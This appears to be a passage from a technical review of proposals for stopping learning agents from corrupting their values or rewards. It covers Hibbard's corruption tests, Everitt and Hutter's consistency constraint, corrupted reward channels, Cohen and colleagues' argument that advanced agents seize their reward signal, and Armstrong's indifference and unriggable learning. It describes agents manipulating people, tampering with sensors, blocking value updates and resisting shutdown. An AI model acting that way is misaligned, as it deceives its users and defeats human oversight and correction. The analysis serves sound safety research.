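Hibbard offered three conditions and required designers to choose one:

- **Condition 1:** δₜ(i−1, n) ≤ 0 for every n from i to t. People must not rate the events more highly at any later date than they did before the action.
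- **Condition 2:** Σₙ δₜ(i−1, n) ≤ 0. The ratings may rise at some dates, but not on average.
- **Condition 3:** Σₙ (n − i + 1) · δₜ(i−1, n) ≤ 0. This is like Condition 2, but later dates count for more.

An action that meets Condition 1 always meets the other two. Conditions 2 and 3 can disagree, as these results for three successive dates show:

| δ at steps i, i+1, i+2 | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
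|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, −0.05, −0.20 | Fails | Passes (sum −0.15) | Passes (weighted sum −0.60) |
| −0.30, −0.05, 0.20 | Fails | Passes (sum −0.15) | Fails (weighted sum 0.20) |
| 0.30, 0.05, −0.20 | Fails | Fails (sum 0.15) | Passes (weighted sum −0.20) |

In the last row, for instance, the weighted sum is 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × (−0.20) = −0.20.

Hibbard described Condition 3 as a test of the slope of a regression line, the straight line that best fits the values of δ. This is true only if the line must start from zero at step i − 1. If the values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an ordinary regression line slopes downwards by 0.1 per step. A test of that slope would accept the action, even though people rate the events more highly at every date after it. Condition 3 rejects the action because the weighted sum in its formula is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. A line that starts from zero slopes upwards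 by about 0.07 per step, so it gives the same result as the formula. Starting from zero makes sense because people at step i − 1 cannot disagree with themselves. Designers should therefore follow Hibbard's formula rather than his description of it.

### Changes that the agent did not cause

Hibbard's formula compares people before and after an action, but people's values change for many reasons unrelated to the agent. If a friend gets the resident interested in a television series on Tuesday, and the robot then shows it to her every evening, her later self will rate those evenings more highly than her Monday self did. The formula then gives the robot's Monday action a 0, even if the robot only watered the plants that day. It doesn't measure whether the robot caused the change, because that would require comparing the resident with the person she would have become if the robot had acted differently.

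Condition 1 is particularly vulnerable because an action fails it if δ rises above 0 even once. Suppose outside influences push δ up or down by the same small amount each day, at random. The chance that δ never rises above 0 is about 25 per cent over ten days and 8 per cent over a hundred, so most harmless actions would eventually get a 0. Conditions 2 and 3 tolerate random changes better, since at least half of the harmless actions would pass, but a steady trend would make harmless actions fail them too.

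An agent that learns from many entries in the record could still find that honest actions pass more often than manipulative ones, and so prefer them. But it would also learn to prefer whatever keeps people from changing. Gardening with a past value of 6.0 and a 25 per cent chance of passing has an expected value of 1.5. If visitors cause the changes, and turning them away reduces the past value to 3.0 but guarantees a pass, then isolating the resident has an expected value of 3.0, twice that of serving her normally.

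Education causes a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Hibbard expected an advanced AI system to reduce poverty and improve education, and he regarded both as major causes of changing values. The test treats education as corruption if better-educated people rate the resulting world more highly than their earlier selves did, but not if education makes them more critical. It measures only whether people have become easier to please, not whether the change was good for them or whether they agreed to it.

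### Alterations that pass the test

Under Conditions 2 and 3, increases at some dates can cancel out decreases at others. The values 0.10, −0.05 and −0.20 could describe a resident whom the robot charms into enjoying television for a day and who then regrets it. The robot manipulated her, but it passes both conditions because of her regret. The values −0.30, −0.05 and 0.20 could describe someone who dislikes a new habit at first and then becomes hooked. These values pass Condition 2, even though the person is easier to please at the latest date, when the robot will be choosing what to do next. Condition 3 rules them out but allows 0.30, 0.05 and −0.20, where a large early effect has partly reversed. Hibbard gave no reason for preferring one condition to another, and each has a serious drawback. Designers who want to avoid these cancellations have to accept Condition 1's many false alarms.

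Even Condition 1 can miss an alteration if the benefits come late. Suppose the robot makes the resident prefer television on the first day, but continues to garden for nine days before turning the television on. Her original self rates the gardening at 0.6 a day and the television at 0, for a past value of about 3.68. Her altered self rates the gardening at 0 and the television at 0.9 a day, for about 3.49. So δ is about −0.19 at every later date, and the action passes all three conditions. This happens because discounting gives the early gardening more weight than the later television. The agent has no reason to plan such a delay, since her original self would value continued gardening at 6.0, but if the delay happens anyway, the alteration will not be recorded as corruption.

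The test also applies only at the moment of change. In the ten-day example, the robot persuaded the resident every morning, and the entries from the second day onwards were 9.0. Her wishes changed on the first day and then stayed the same, so δ is 0 for the nine later entries, and they all pass. The first entry was already 0, so the test leaves the record unchanged, with persuasion averaging 8.1 and gardening 6.0. An accurate program would learn that persuading someone whose wishes haven't been changed is worth nothing, but it could have learned that without the test.

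So the test helps most in cases like the flattery, where an action already looks acceptable to the people it will alter. Such cases may be common, because simulated judges see only a short part of the future and can miss an earlier alteration. The test would add some protection if the altered people rated the scene even more highly, but if both groups gave it the top rating, δ would be 0 and the alteration would pass.

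### Whether the agent would still block its updates

Hibbard told Fallenstein that the self-modelling agent can avoid an inconsistent definition because it learns a function that maps its history and a proposed action to a value. This function can cover every part of the agent's definition, including how its model and utility function change over time. In his book, Hibbard also wrote that the agent learns the procedure that produces its changing values, not just its current utility function. Since the agent expects its judges to change, it should not find any rule in its program an unwelcome interruption.

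This argument is right about the record as a whole. People as they are on Monday morning judge Monday's action, people as they are on Friday morning judge Friday's, and the agent can learn this pattern. But within a single entry, the people alive before the action judge everything that follows it, including events long after their wishes have changed.

The household robot shows why this matters. Suppose the resident wants gardening on Monday and television from Tuesday onwards, for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot. On Monday, the robot gardens, and it can either leave its program alone or alter it so that it will always garden. With a long record and γ at 0.9, Hibbard's formulas give these results:

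| What the robot does on Monday | Value by her Monday wishes | Value by her later wishes | δ from Tuesday | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its program alone and serves her new wish | 0.6 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Alters its program so that it always gardens | 6.0 | 0 | −6.0 | 6.0 |

Even without the test, the robot would rather stop its values from changing, because her Monday self scores its later work at 6.0 if they stay fixed and 0.6 if they change. The test makes the problem worse. Under all three conditions, it counts the robot's willingness to follow her new wish as a sign that the robot altered her, and it accepts the robot that ignores her from Tuesday onwards.

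Hibbard did not consider a case like this, and his claim that the design avoids the inconsistency seems too strong. The agent learns from past actions, so it might never discover the benefit of altering its program if it has never tried to. But this protection lasts only while the agent is unaware of the benefit, and a more capable agent could work it out from the same procedure that Hibbard wanted it to learn.

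A designer could judge each day's events by the people of that day, which would remove the motive to block updates. But the agent would then gain directly from altering people, because persuading the resident on Monday would raise the value of Monday's entry. The test for corruption would be the only safeguard against this, and it cannot distinguish the robot's influence from a friend's.

### Learning to avoid corruption that has not happened yet

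The test applies only to actions the agent has already taken, so it affects future actions only through the learned program, which must predict which new actions would fail. Hibbard acknowledged that everything depends on how accurately the program generalises from the past to the future. If the robot has received a 0 each for flattering the resident and hiding her gardening gloves, it may learn to avoid flattery and hiding things, but it may not learn to avoid changing the dose of her medicine, which has little in common with either except its effect on what she wants.

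Everitt and Hutter described a test that the agent applies to a plan before acting on it. The test compares the reward predictor's current estimates with what the agent expects those estimates to be later, and rejects any plan that would predictably change them. The agent doesn't need to have seen similar corruption before, but it does need to predict how its plan would affect the predictor. They noted that in some cases every available plan might fail the test, a problem that Hibbard's Condition 1 shares.

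Part of Hibbard's design could help with unfamiliar cases. He suggested giving the agent ready-made functions, including parts of the procedure for computing human values, that its learned programs could use without becoming much longer. A program that used them could simulate the resident before and after a change of medicine and predict that the change would fail the test, whereas a program without them would have to rely on whether changing medicine resembles flattery. But Hibbard did not require the learned program to use these functions, because he wanted to leave room for better methods that designers had not anticipated.

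The agent also needs failures to learn from. Hibbard planned a training stage, between the period when the agent only observes and the period when it acts freely, in which designers force it to try certain actions so that it can learn the value of each. His list includes improving itself, making random choices, suffering damage and protecting itself, but not altering people. Leaving this out is understandable, since designers would have to manipulate real people to provide examples, but it means the agent gets no deliberate training on what the test is supposed to prevent.

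Simulated people would be an alternative. Hibbard separately proposed testing AI designs in a simulated world that an observing agent has learned from the real one. Designers would examine the results only after the simulation finished, so that the AI could not bargain with them during the run. An agent could try many kinds of manipulation there without harming anyone. However, the simulated people would come from a learned model, so if that model is wrong about how people respond to manipulation, the training will be wrong in the same way.

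Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would avoid corrupting people, but he thought designers might be able to estimate the probability that it would. He cited an argument by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter that statistical learning is far more efficient than exact logical reasoning. He reasoned that if practical AI relies on statistics, safety may have to rely on statistical confidence too.

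That is a reasonable standard for familiar situations, but it requires a lot of evidence. If designers run 300 independent trials and see no corruption, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. At a rate just under that, an agent that takes 100 actions a day could still corrupt someone about once a day. The estimate also applies only if future situations resemble the trials, so it is of little use for an agent that has just acquired new abilities, which is the kind of agent Hibbard designed the framework to describe.

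### Keeping the design intention as the agent grows

Hibbard also asked whether the agent would continue to do what its designers intended as it acquired more resources. His earlier proof that an ideal agent will not choose to replace its policy does not apply to the self-modelling agent, which breaks the proof's assumptions in four ways. The agent only approximates the best choice, it does not work out the consequences of its future policy step by step, the environment can modify it directly, and it sometimes chooses at random. It chooses at random when a rival might otherwise predict its move, as in a game where one player wins by matching the other's move.

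He answered each point with a way to reduce the risk. Designers can wait to release the agent until its estimated errors fall below a set threshold. The success of programs such as the Atari player suggests that learned predictions of value can be accurate enough in practice. The agent can put substantial resources into defending itself from outside interference, and it will choose at random only when it expects to gain from it.

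Hibbard also showed that the earlier proof can cover a simplified version of the design, in which the agent is ideal and has unlimited computing power. It gets its utility from the people of the previous step if every past action meets the chosen condition, and otherwise its utility is 0. This agent will not choose to change its utility function, but the function itself is alarming. A single failed action reduces its utility to 0 for as long as the failure stands, and a friend's recommendation could cause that failure. During that time, the agent has no reason to prefer a good day for the resident to a terrible one, except as a way to reverse the failure.

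Hibbard proposed that the real agent's set of possible actions should not include any that directly rewrite its program. The agent could still do so indirectly, for example by building another machine to operate on it, and he thought that no simple filter could exclude every such method. The agent should therefore have no motive to change its program. To reduce the motive, he wanted the program to allow improvements, with built-in functions for checking that new code and hardware work correctly. He also wanted the agent to decide whether to acquire more resources based on its estimate of human values. If the program instead required the agent to expand or protect itself, the agent might take resources from people or disable them as a precaution.

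These safeguards would help against errors and accidents, but they would not remove the motive that comes from judging the distant future by the people of today, because that motive is part of the value formula. Hibbard admitted that his complete proposal, summarised in eight parts, is complex and likely to contain errors, and that there is very little prospect of proving it ethical.

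## Everitt and Hutter's agent that treats reward as evidence

Hibbard's self-modelling agent tests an action for corruption only after taking it. The agent in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) tests the action first, using an early version of the check they described again in 2018. People control this agent by giving it rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it uses each reward as evidence about which utility function is the right one, and tries to maximise that function rather than the reward. Unlike with Hibbard's model-based agents, designers don't have to write the utility function themselves. They also don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

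### Received rewards and honest rewards

In the model, the agent takes an action a, which leads to a state s. The state includes both the outside world and the condition of the agent's sensors. A person whose true utility function is u* looks at the result and gives a reward of u*(s). The sensors may change this number before it reaches the agent, as in Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The agent receives r = d(u*(s)), where the function d is the effect of the sensors on rewards in state s.

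The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B is its environment model. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in that state.
- C holds its beliefs about value. C(u) is the weight it gives to each candidate utility function before it sees the reward, and C(r | s) is the total weight of the functions that give state s a utility of exactly r.

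When a reward arrives, the agent discards every utility function that gives the state a utility different from the reward and scales up the weights of the rest. The new weights are C(u | s, r).

B predicts the reward that will arrive, while C predicts the reward that an honest judge would give. If the sensors work properly, the two should agree. Suppose a chess-playing agent has altered its sensor to report a win, worth 1, whatever happens. B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns it only the combined weight of the utility functions that count the position on the board as a win.

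### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

The agent values an action by the utility it expects after it has learned from the reward:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The sum runs over every state, reward and utility function. Everitt and Hutter proved that maximising this sum is equivalent to maximising reward. Once the agent has received a reward r, every utility function it still considers possible gives the state a utility of r. Its expected utility is therefore r, even if the reward is false. An agent that used this formula without further restriction would tamper with its sensors whenever a reward-maximiser would.

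In one of their examples, a chess agent can either keep the game level or lose it. It gives a weight of 2/3 to the ordinary rules, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth 1. A level game is worth 0 under both. The agent does best by losing and making its sensor report a reward of 1. That report rules out the ordinary rules and leaves only the second function, so the agent expects a utility of 1. It has made itself certain of the wrong goal without deceiving itself about the board. The household robot makes itself certain of the wrong goal in the same way if it persuades the resident to say "television" and takes her answer at face value.

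### The consistency-preserving constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to limit which actions the agent may consider. An action a is "consistency preserving" if, for every reward r,

B(s | a) > 0 ⟹ B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, it expects each reward with the same probability that its beliefs about value give to that reward. It chooses the allowed action with the highest V(a).

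The theorem that supports this constraint needs only a short calculation. By Bayes' theorem, the new weight C(u | s, r) equals C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives the state a utility of r and 0 otherwise. To find the average new weight, the agent multiplies by B(r | s) and adds up over all rewards. Under the constraint, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel, so the average new weight of each function is just its old weight, C(u). The value of an action then reduces to

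V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The formula no longer contains the reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing the reward. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than a level game.

The agent can still learn, because the constraint applies to the average over possible rewards, not to the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change a person's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

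Everitt and Hutter also allow other kinds of evidence to replace the reward, so the test can apply to the resident's answer. The robot starts with equal weights on gardening and television, so C assigns the answer "television" a probability of 0.5.

| What the robot does | Probability by B that she says "television" | Average weight on television afterwards | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
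| Persuades her, with certain success | 1 | 1 | No |
| Tries to persuade her, with an even chance of success | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |

The constraint rules out persuasion because persuasion moves the expected weight on television from 0.5 to 1 before the robot has learned any fact about her. Unlike a partial discount on persuaded answers, the constraint rejects an action for any predictable shift, however small. It applies whether the robot would change only what she says or what she actually wants, since the robot could predict her answer in both cases.

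The constraint is so strict that it also rules out a truthful remark about rain if the remark would raise the chance of the answer "television" to 0.8. A designer could avoid this by including candidate functions that depend on the weather, such as "gardening if it is dry, television if it is wet", so that the probability of "television" also rises under C. But she would then have to decide in advance which influences on her wishes are legitimate.

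Some tampering also passes the test. If the robot made the resident answer at random, B would still give "television" a probability of 0.5. Swapping her two answers would pass too, and the robot would then confidently act on the wrong wish. Everitt and Hutter accepted that their constraint is weaker than a ban on tampering. Their theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to scramble the evidence, and they expected that scrambling it would usually take effort the agent could better spend elsewhere.

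However, Everitt and Hutter's chess example makes the constraint look weaker than it is. They list an action that loses the game and swaps rewards of 1 and −1 as consistency preserving. In the lost position, a reward of 1 would then have probability 2/3 under B but 1/3 under C, so the action does not meet their own definition.

### What the theorem needs

B and C must agree whenever the sensors work. Everitt and Hutter suggested deriving C from B, using a few states that the designers know to be free of tampering. In each of these states, the probability of a reward under B must equal the total weight under C of the utility functions that predict it, which gives a set of equations for the weights. The number of states needed is at least the number of candidate functions divided by the number of possible rewards. The method works only for a finite list of candidates, and Everitt and Hutter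 left open what happens if no set of weights satisfies the equations exactly.

The agent also needs at least one allowed action. This is hard to guarantee because the constraint applies to every state with a probability above zero. An action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the reward sensor stuck at 1 is ruled out. A realistic environment model might give every action some such chance, leaving the agent with no allowed actions. Everitt and Hutter asked whether the constraint could apply on average across states instead. That would be more practical, but it might let the agent offset a manipulation in one state with an opposite one in another, much as Hibbard's Condition 2 allows between dates.

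Everitt and Hutter also assumed that the agent's sensors accurately report the rewards people give unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. Since the agent has no incentive to interfere, the rewards it receives remain accurate, and it is right to learn from them. Everitt and Hutter noted that the agent might still damage its sensors by accident, or that someone else might tamper with them.

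Finally, the theorem covers only one action followed by one reward. Asking the resident and then serving her takes two steps, so the robot would have to apply the test at each step with updated weights. Everitt and Hutter left this extension to later work. They rejected a simpler design in which the agent plans by its present weights, because such an agent would have a reason to block its own learning. Their agent plans by its future weights, as Dewey's value learner does.

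Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a world of 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of every reward, always report −3 or always report 3. There were seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. A reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent worked out the weights in C accurately from two well-chosen states with a working sensor. Under most settings, only states with a working sensor passed the constraint, so it chose one of those. The program already contained a correct description of how each sensor condition changed rewards. The experiment therefore confirms the mathematics, but an agent that had to learn those effects would face a harder problem.

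### Rewards that are already wrong

Constraining the agent's actions does not help if some rewards are wrong before the agent does anything. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper models such cases by giving every state a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward.

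Without some limit on how observed rewards can differ from true ones, the agent cannot tell whether the rewards it observes are true. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 0.9 for baking and 0.1 for tidying. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0.1 for baking and 0.9 for tidying, with a fault that distorts both. The robot receives the same data in either case, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 at each step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues used this argument to prove that every agent's worst-case loss, measured against an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

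They then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states were corrupt, that the agent could reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards were common. Even so, a reward-maximiser can lose almost everything, and so can an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one. If 100 states might be corrupt and only two of them are, the average loss can still reach 0.99 per step. The evidence-based agent settles in the state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes there will reveal the mistake. Everitt and Hutter's earlier agent avoids this only because they assumed that sensors do not fail by themselves.

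The difficulty arises because a reinforcement learning agent can learn the reward of a state only by being in it. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room distorts what the agent observes there. If the agent sees a reward of 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. But if it can ask about both rooms from each of them, and gets the answer "0 and 1" both times, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both rooms would have to be distorting what it observes.

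If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state by observing it either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, observations from five states are enough, because at least three must be correct and agree.

Several ways of teaching values can provide such checks. A supervisor can evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, and stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a person helps less, because it mainly provides information about situations that person could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues thought agents with several kinds of evidence would probably be safest. They pointed out that people also learn values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgements.

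The proof requires corruption to depend on where the agent is when it receives the evidence. A broken sensor in the shower fits this condition, but a resident whose mind the robot has changed does not. She will say "television" in the kitchen, the garden and the laboratory, so a majority vote will give the wrong answer. A letter she wrote before the robot arrived would be a better check, because the robot could not have influenced it. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the pattern of corruption is fixed, and left open the case in which the agent's own actions change it.

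Choosing partly at random can help an agent that has no way to cross-check its rewards. Everitt and colleagues proposed an agent that picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, a method called quantilisation. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and high rewards are common, its average loss is at most about 0.06. They tested it in a small grid where one square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. When four other squares had a true reward of 0.9, an ordinary learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of only 0.01. The random-choice agents earned a true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38. In that case, all three thresholds left the same two squares to choose from, one good and one corrupt, so choosing evenly between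 them should have earned about 0.45 each time. The results support the method more strongly when good options are plentiful than when they are rare.

### Is the reward the world or the signal?

In 2012 Hutter thought his imagined robot probably would not tamper with its reward, but he later helped develop a stronger argument that capable agents will. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. It may be rewarded for the number on the box or for the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, all the agent's past data fit both explanations.

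The agent can settle the question by holding a card with "1" on it in front of the camera. It will receive a reward of 1, because its reward is whatever number the camera reads. It then has a reason to keep the camera fixed on the card and to stop anyone from removing the card. In a popular summary in The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

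Their argument rests on six assumptions about an advanced agent that plans over the long term in an environment it has to learn about:

1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally when it is uncertain.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the explanation that reward is the signal.
4. It can test the two explanations at a small cost.
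5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the opponents are people trying to regain control.

The more an agent could gain from what a test reveals, the more reward it can give up to run the test. The household robot averages 0.75 a day by honest work. If reward is the signal, it could instead give itself 1 a day from the second day onwards, which is worth an extra 2.25 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. A test that uses up 0.05 of reward is worthwhile once the robot gives this explanation a probability above 0.05/2.25, or about 2 per cent. If the test used up a whole day's work, the threshold would be 33 per cent. A more patient robot, with a discount factor of 0.99, would run the shorter test at a probability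 of 0.2 per cent. Agents that care only about the near future are less likely to find such tests worthwhile, so Cohen and his co-authors listed short-sighted agents among the possible remedies.

Cohen acknowledged that the third assumption may fail in a simple setting. If an agent has only encountered chess positions, the shortest explanation of its rewards is a world that consists of a chessboard. To explain them by the signal, it would also have to assume a computer that runs the game and stores the score. An agent that works in the physical world already needs to model things like computers, so it has much less reason to dismiss the signal as the explanation.

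Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two researchers who study how training shapes an AI system's aims, disputed a different part of the argument. They hold that rewards shape an agent's aims but don't necessarily become its aims. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then deliberately pursue it. He argued that an agent with this habit would use it elsewhere too. That seems convincing for agents that can learn what success means only from rewards, but less so for agents that start with other aims. Pope also pointed out that an agent with other aims might still take control of its reward button to stop further training from changing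 them.

The third assumption does not hold for Everitt and Hutter's agent if its designers choose the candidate utility functions well. If every candidate depends only on the world outside the sensors, the explanation that reward is the signal has zero weight, and no evidence can raise it. The agent may know exactly how to fool the camera, but this knowledge belongs to B and does not affect what is valuable under C. The constraint also blocks the test in the fourth assumption, because holding up the card would guarantee a reward of 1, which is not certain under C. The design does not rule out the other four assumptions, and a version that plans over many steps would need most of the abilities they describe to be useful.

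But the designers must be able to tell which parts of a state describe the sensors. This may be impossible if the agent has learned its own way of representing the world, as a neural network does. Everitt and Hutter acknowledged that the pool might then include a function whose value always equals the reported reward, and that such a function would fit every reward the agent received. They hoped that it would start with too little weight to matter. They also suggested using functions that add up value over many small parts of the state, so that the part describing the sensor could contribute only a little.

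A low starting weight may not be enough if sensors sometimes fail. Suppose the robot's pool contains the gardening function, the television function and a function that values the signal. The resident wants gardening. On the first day the robot gardens and she gives it 0.6, but an unforeseen fault in her button makes the reward arrive as 0. The robot discards the gardening function, which predicted 0.6. On the second day it turns on the television and she gives it 0, so it discards the television function too. Only the signal function remains. B and C now agree that a button stuck at 1 would produce a reward of 1, so the constraint allows the robot to jam it at 1. Designers could make the robot tolerate occasional mismatches, but the signal function would still gain weight with every fault the robot failed to recognise, because it is the only candidate that is never wrong about the reward.

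## Learning processes that cannot be rigged or influenced

Everitt and Hutter's agent may take only actions that leave its expected beliefs about value unchanged. A year earlier, Armstrong reached a similar requirement by asking when an agent that is still learning its values has a reason to interfere with that learning. He called such interference motivated value selection. An agent could do this without threats, by asking its questions when people are tired, wording them in a leading way, picking the person most likely to give the answer it prefers, or not asking at all.

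### Cake or death

In Armstrong's main example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two possibilities, that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the matching utility function. It can also ask which is right, and it will believe the answer.

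Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between cake and death, causes three deaths and expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to get the answer.

This agent judges each future by the weights it will give to utility functions at the end, as Dewey's value learner does. It goes wrong because it can predict the answer without already believing it. Armstrong's remedy was "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no action change the expected probability of any utility function.

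Armstrong then showed that the rule is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source offers to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". If it listened, it would make one of the hard one, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to listen. But listening leaves the expected probability of each utility function at 0.5, so the rule is not violated.

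His stronger condition covers every utility function u, every action a and every fact f:

E[P(u | f, a)] = P(u | f)

If f is "death is easy", an agent that knows what the source would say must already give killing a probability of 0 when death is easy. It will then make the hard thing whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and thought that requiring it for every fact might be too strict to be useful, so he turned to a cruder design.

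### Compensating the agent for a change of values

Armstrong's indifferent agent maximises one utility function, u, until a signal tells it to switch to another, v. When it switches, its program also adds compensation, so that it now maximises

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

When the agent switches utility functions, the program subtracts the utility the agent expects under the new function and adds the utility it would have expected under the old one. The signal to switch passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, which gives "no switch" a definite meaning.

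Suppose the household robot is serving television and expects a total of 9.0 from it. The resident is about to switch the robot to gardening, from which it expects 6.0. After the switch, its expected total is 6.0 − 6.0 + 9.0 = 9.0, the same as if the signal had failed. If it steered her towards a third pastime worth 2.0, its expected total would be 2.0 − 2.0 + 9.0 = 9.0. The robot therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch, hastening it or changing its direction. After the switch to gardening, the −6.0 and +9.0 are constants, so the robot gardens as well as it can.

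The idea of indifference came from the problem of an off button. An AI that expects to lose utility when someone presses the button has a reason to seize control of it. In 2010 Armstrong suggested changing the AI's values so that each world in which the shutdown signal gets through has the same utility as the matching world in which it fails. The AI then behaves as if shutdown were impossible, although it knows otherwise. This avoids making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button, a false belief that might have unpredictable effects. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) surveys a family of such designs.

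An agent that doesn't care whether the button works has no reason to look after it. Armstrong noted that it might dismantle the button for raw materials. He also cited work with Nate Soares and others showing that such an agent may let the machinery that updates its values decay, or build assistants that lack that machinery. The agent will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. The day before its switch to gardening, the robot could sell the spade to pay for a slightly sharper television picture, because the compensation will make up for the ruined gardening.

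The indifferent agent also has no incentive to learn, so it will not ask the resident anything if asking takes effort. Designers could add a reward for learning, but this would disturb the agent's indifference, and Armstrong claimed only that the designers could estimate the effect precisely.

The random device also poses a problem because, before the switch, the agent plans as if the device will block the signal, which almost never happens. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), warned that reasoning from very unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs. If the chance of a block is one in a trillion, an agent that supposes one has occurred may conclude that its senses are probably deceiving it.

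### What counts as learning

Compensation stops the agent from interfering by making it indifferent to the result. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that are not indifferent and looks for learning processes they cannot exploit.

Their agent has a single life of n steps, during which it learns its utility function and acts on it. (They write "reward function", but their functions score complete histories.) Let h be a complete history, π the agent's policy and μ one of the environments it might be in. A learning process is any rule that gives P(u | h), the probability that u is the right utility function given h. The agent plans the same way as Dewey's value learner.

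The definition of a learning process is loose enough to include an agent writing down a goal for itself and then reading it.

A process is **unriggable** if, after every partial history hₘ, the sum

Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u

is the same for every policy π. The inner sum is a mixture of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their final probabilities. The agent may become certain of one candidate or another, but nothing it does can change the mixture it expects on average.

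A process is **uninfluenceable** if there is some rule P(u | μ), linking environments to utility functions, such that for every complete history

P(u | h) = Σ_μ P(u | μ) · P(μ | h)

In a learning process that cannot be influenced, the environment alone determines how probable each utility function is. The agent learns about its utility function only by learning which environment it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, average P(u | h) over all the histories that a policy might produce:

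Σₕ P(h | π) · P(u | h) = Σ_μ P(u | μ) · Σₕ P(h | π) · P(μ | h) = Σ_μ P(u | μ) · P(μ)

The last step holds because the agent's policy cannot change which environment the agent is in, so the agent's later probabilities for an environment must average out to its present probability. The result therefore does not depend on the policy π. The same argument works from any partial history.

By these definitions, the household robot's learning is riggable if the robot takes the resident's answers at face value, because its expected final weight on television is 0.5 if it asks her and 1 if it persuades her. The learning is uninfluenceable if the robot uses Bayes' theorem to infer what she wanted when she woke, because that is a fact about the environment.

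### Influence without a predictable direction

An agent can interfere with an unriggable learning process as long as it does not change the average outcome. Armstrong and colleagues illustrated this with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and accepts the answer. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

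| What the child believes | Expected weight on banking after asking the mother | After asking the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

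When the parents answer independently, there is a possible world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that world, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. For the process to be uninfluenceable, both would have to be the right career in the same world, which is impossible.

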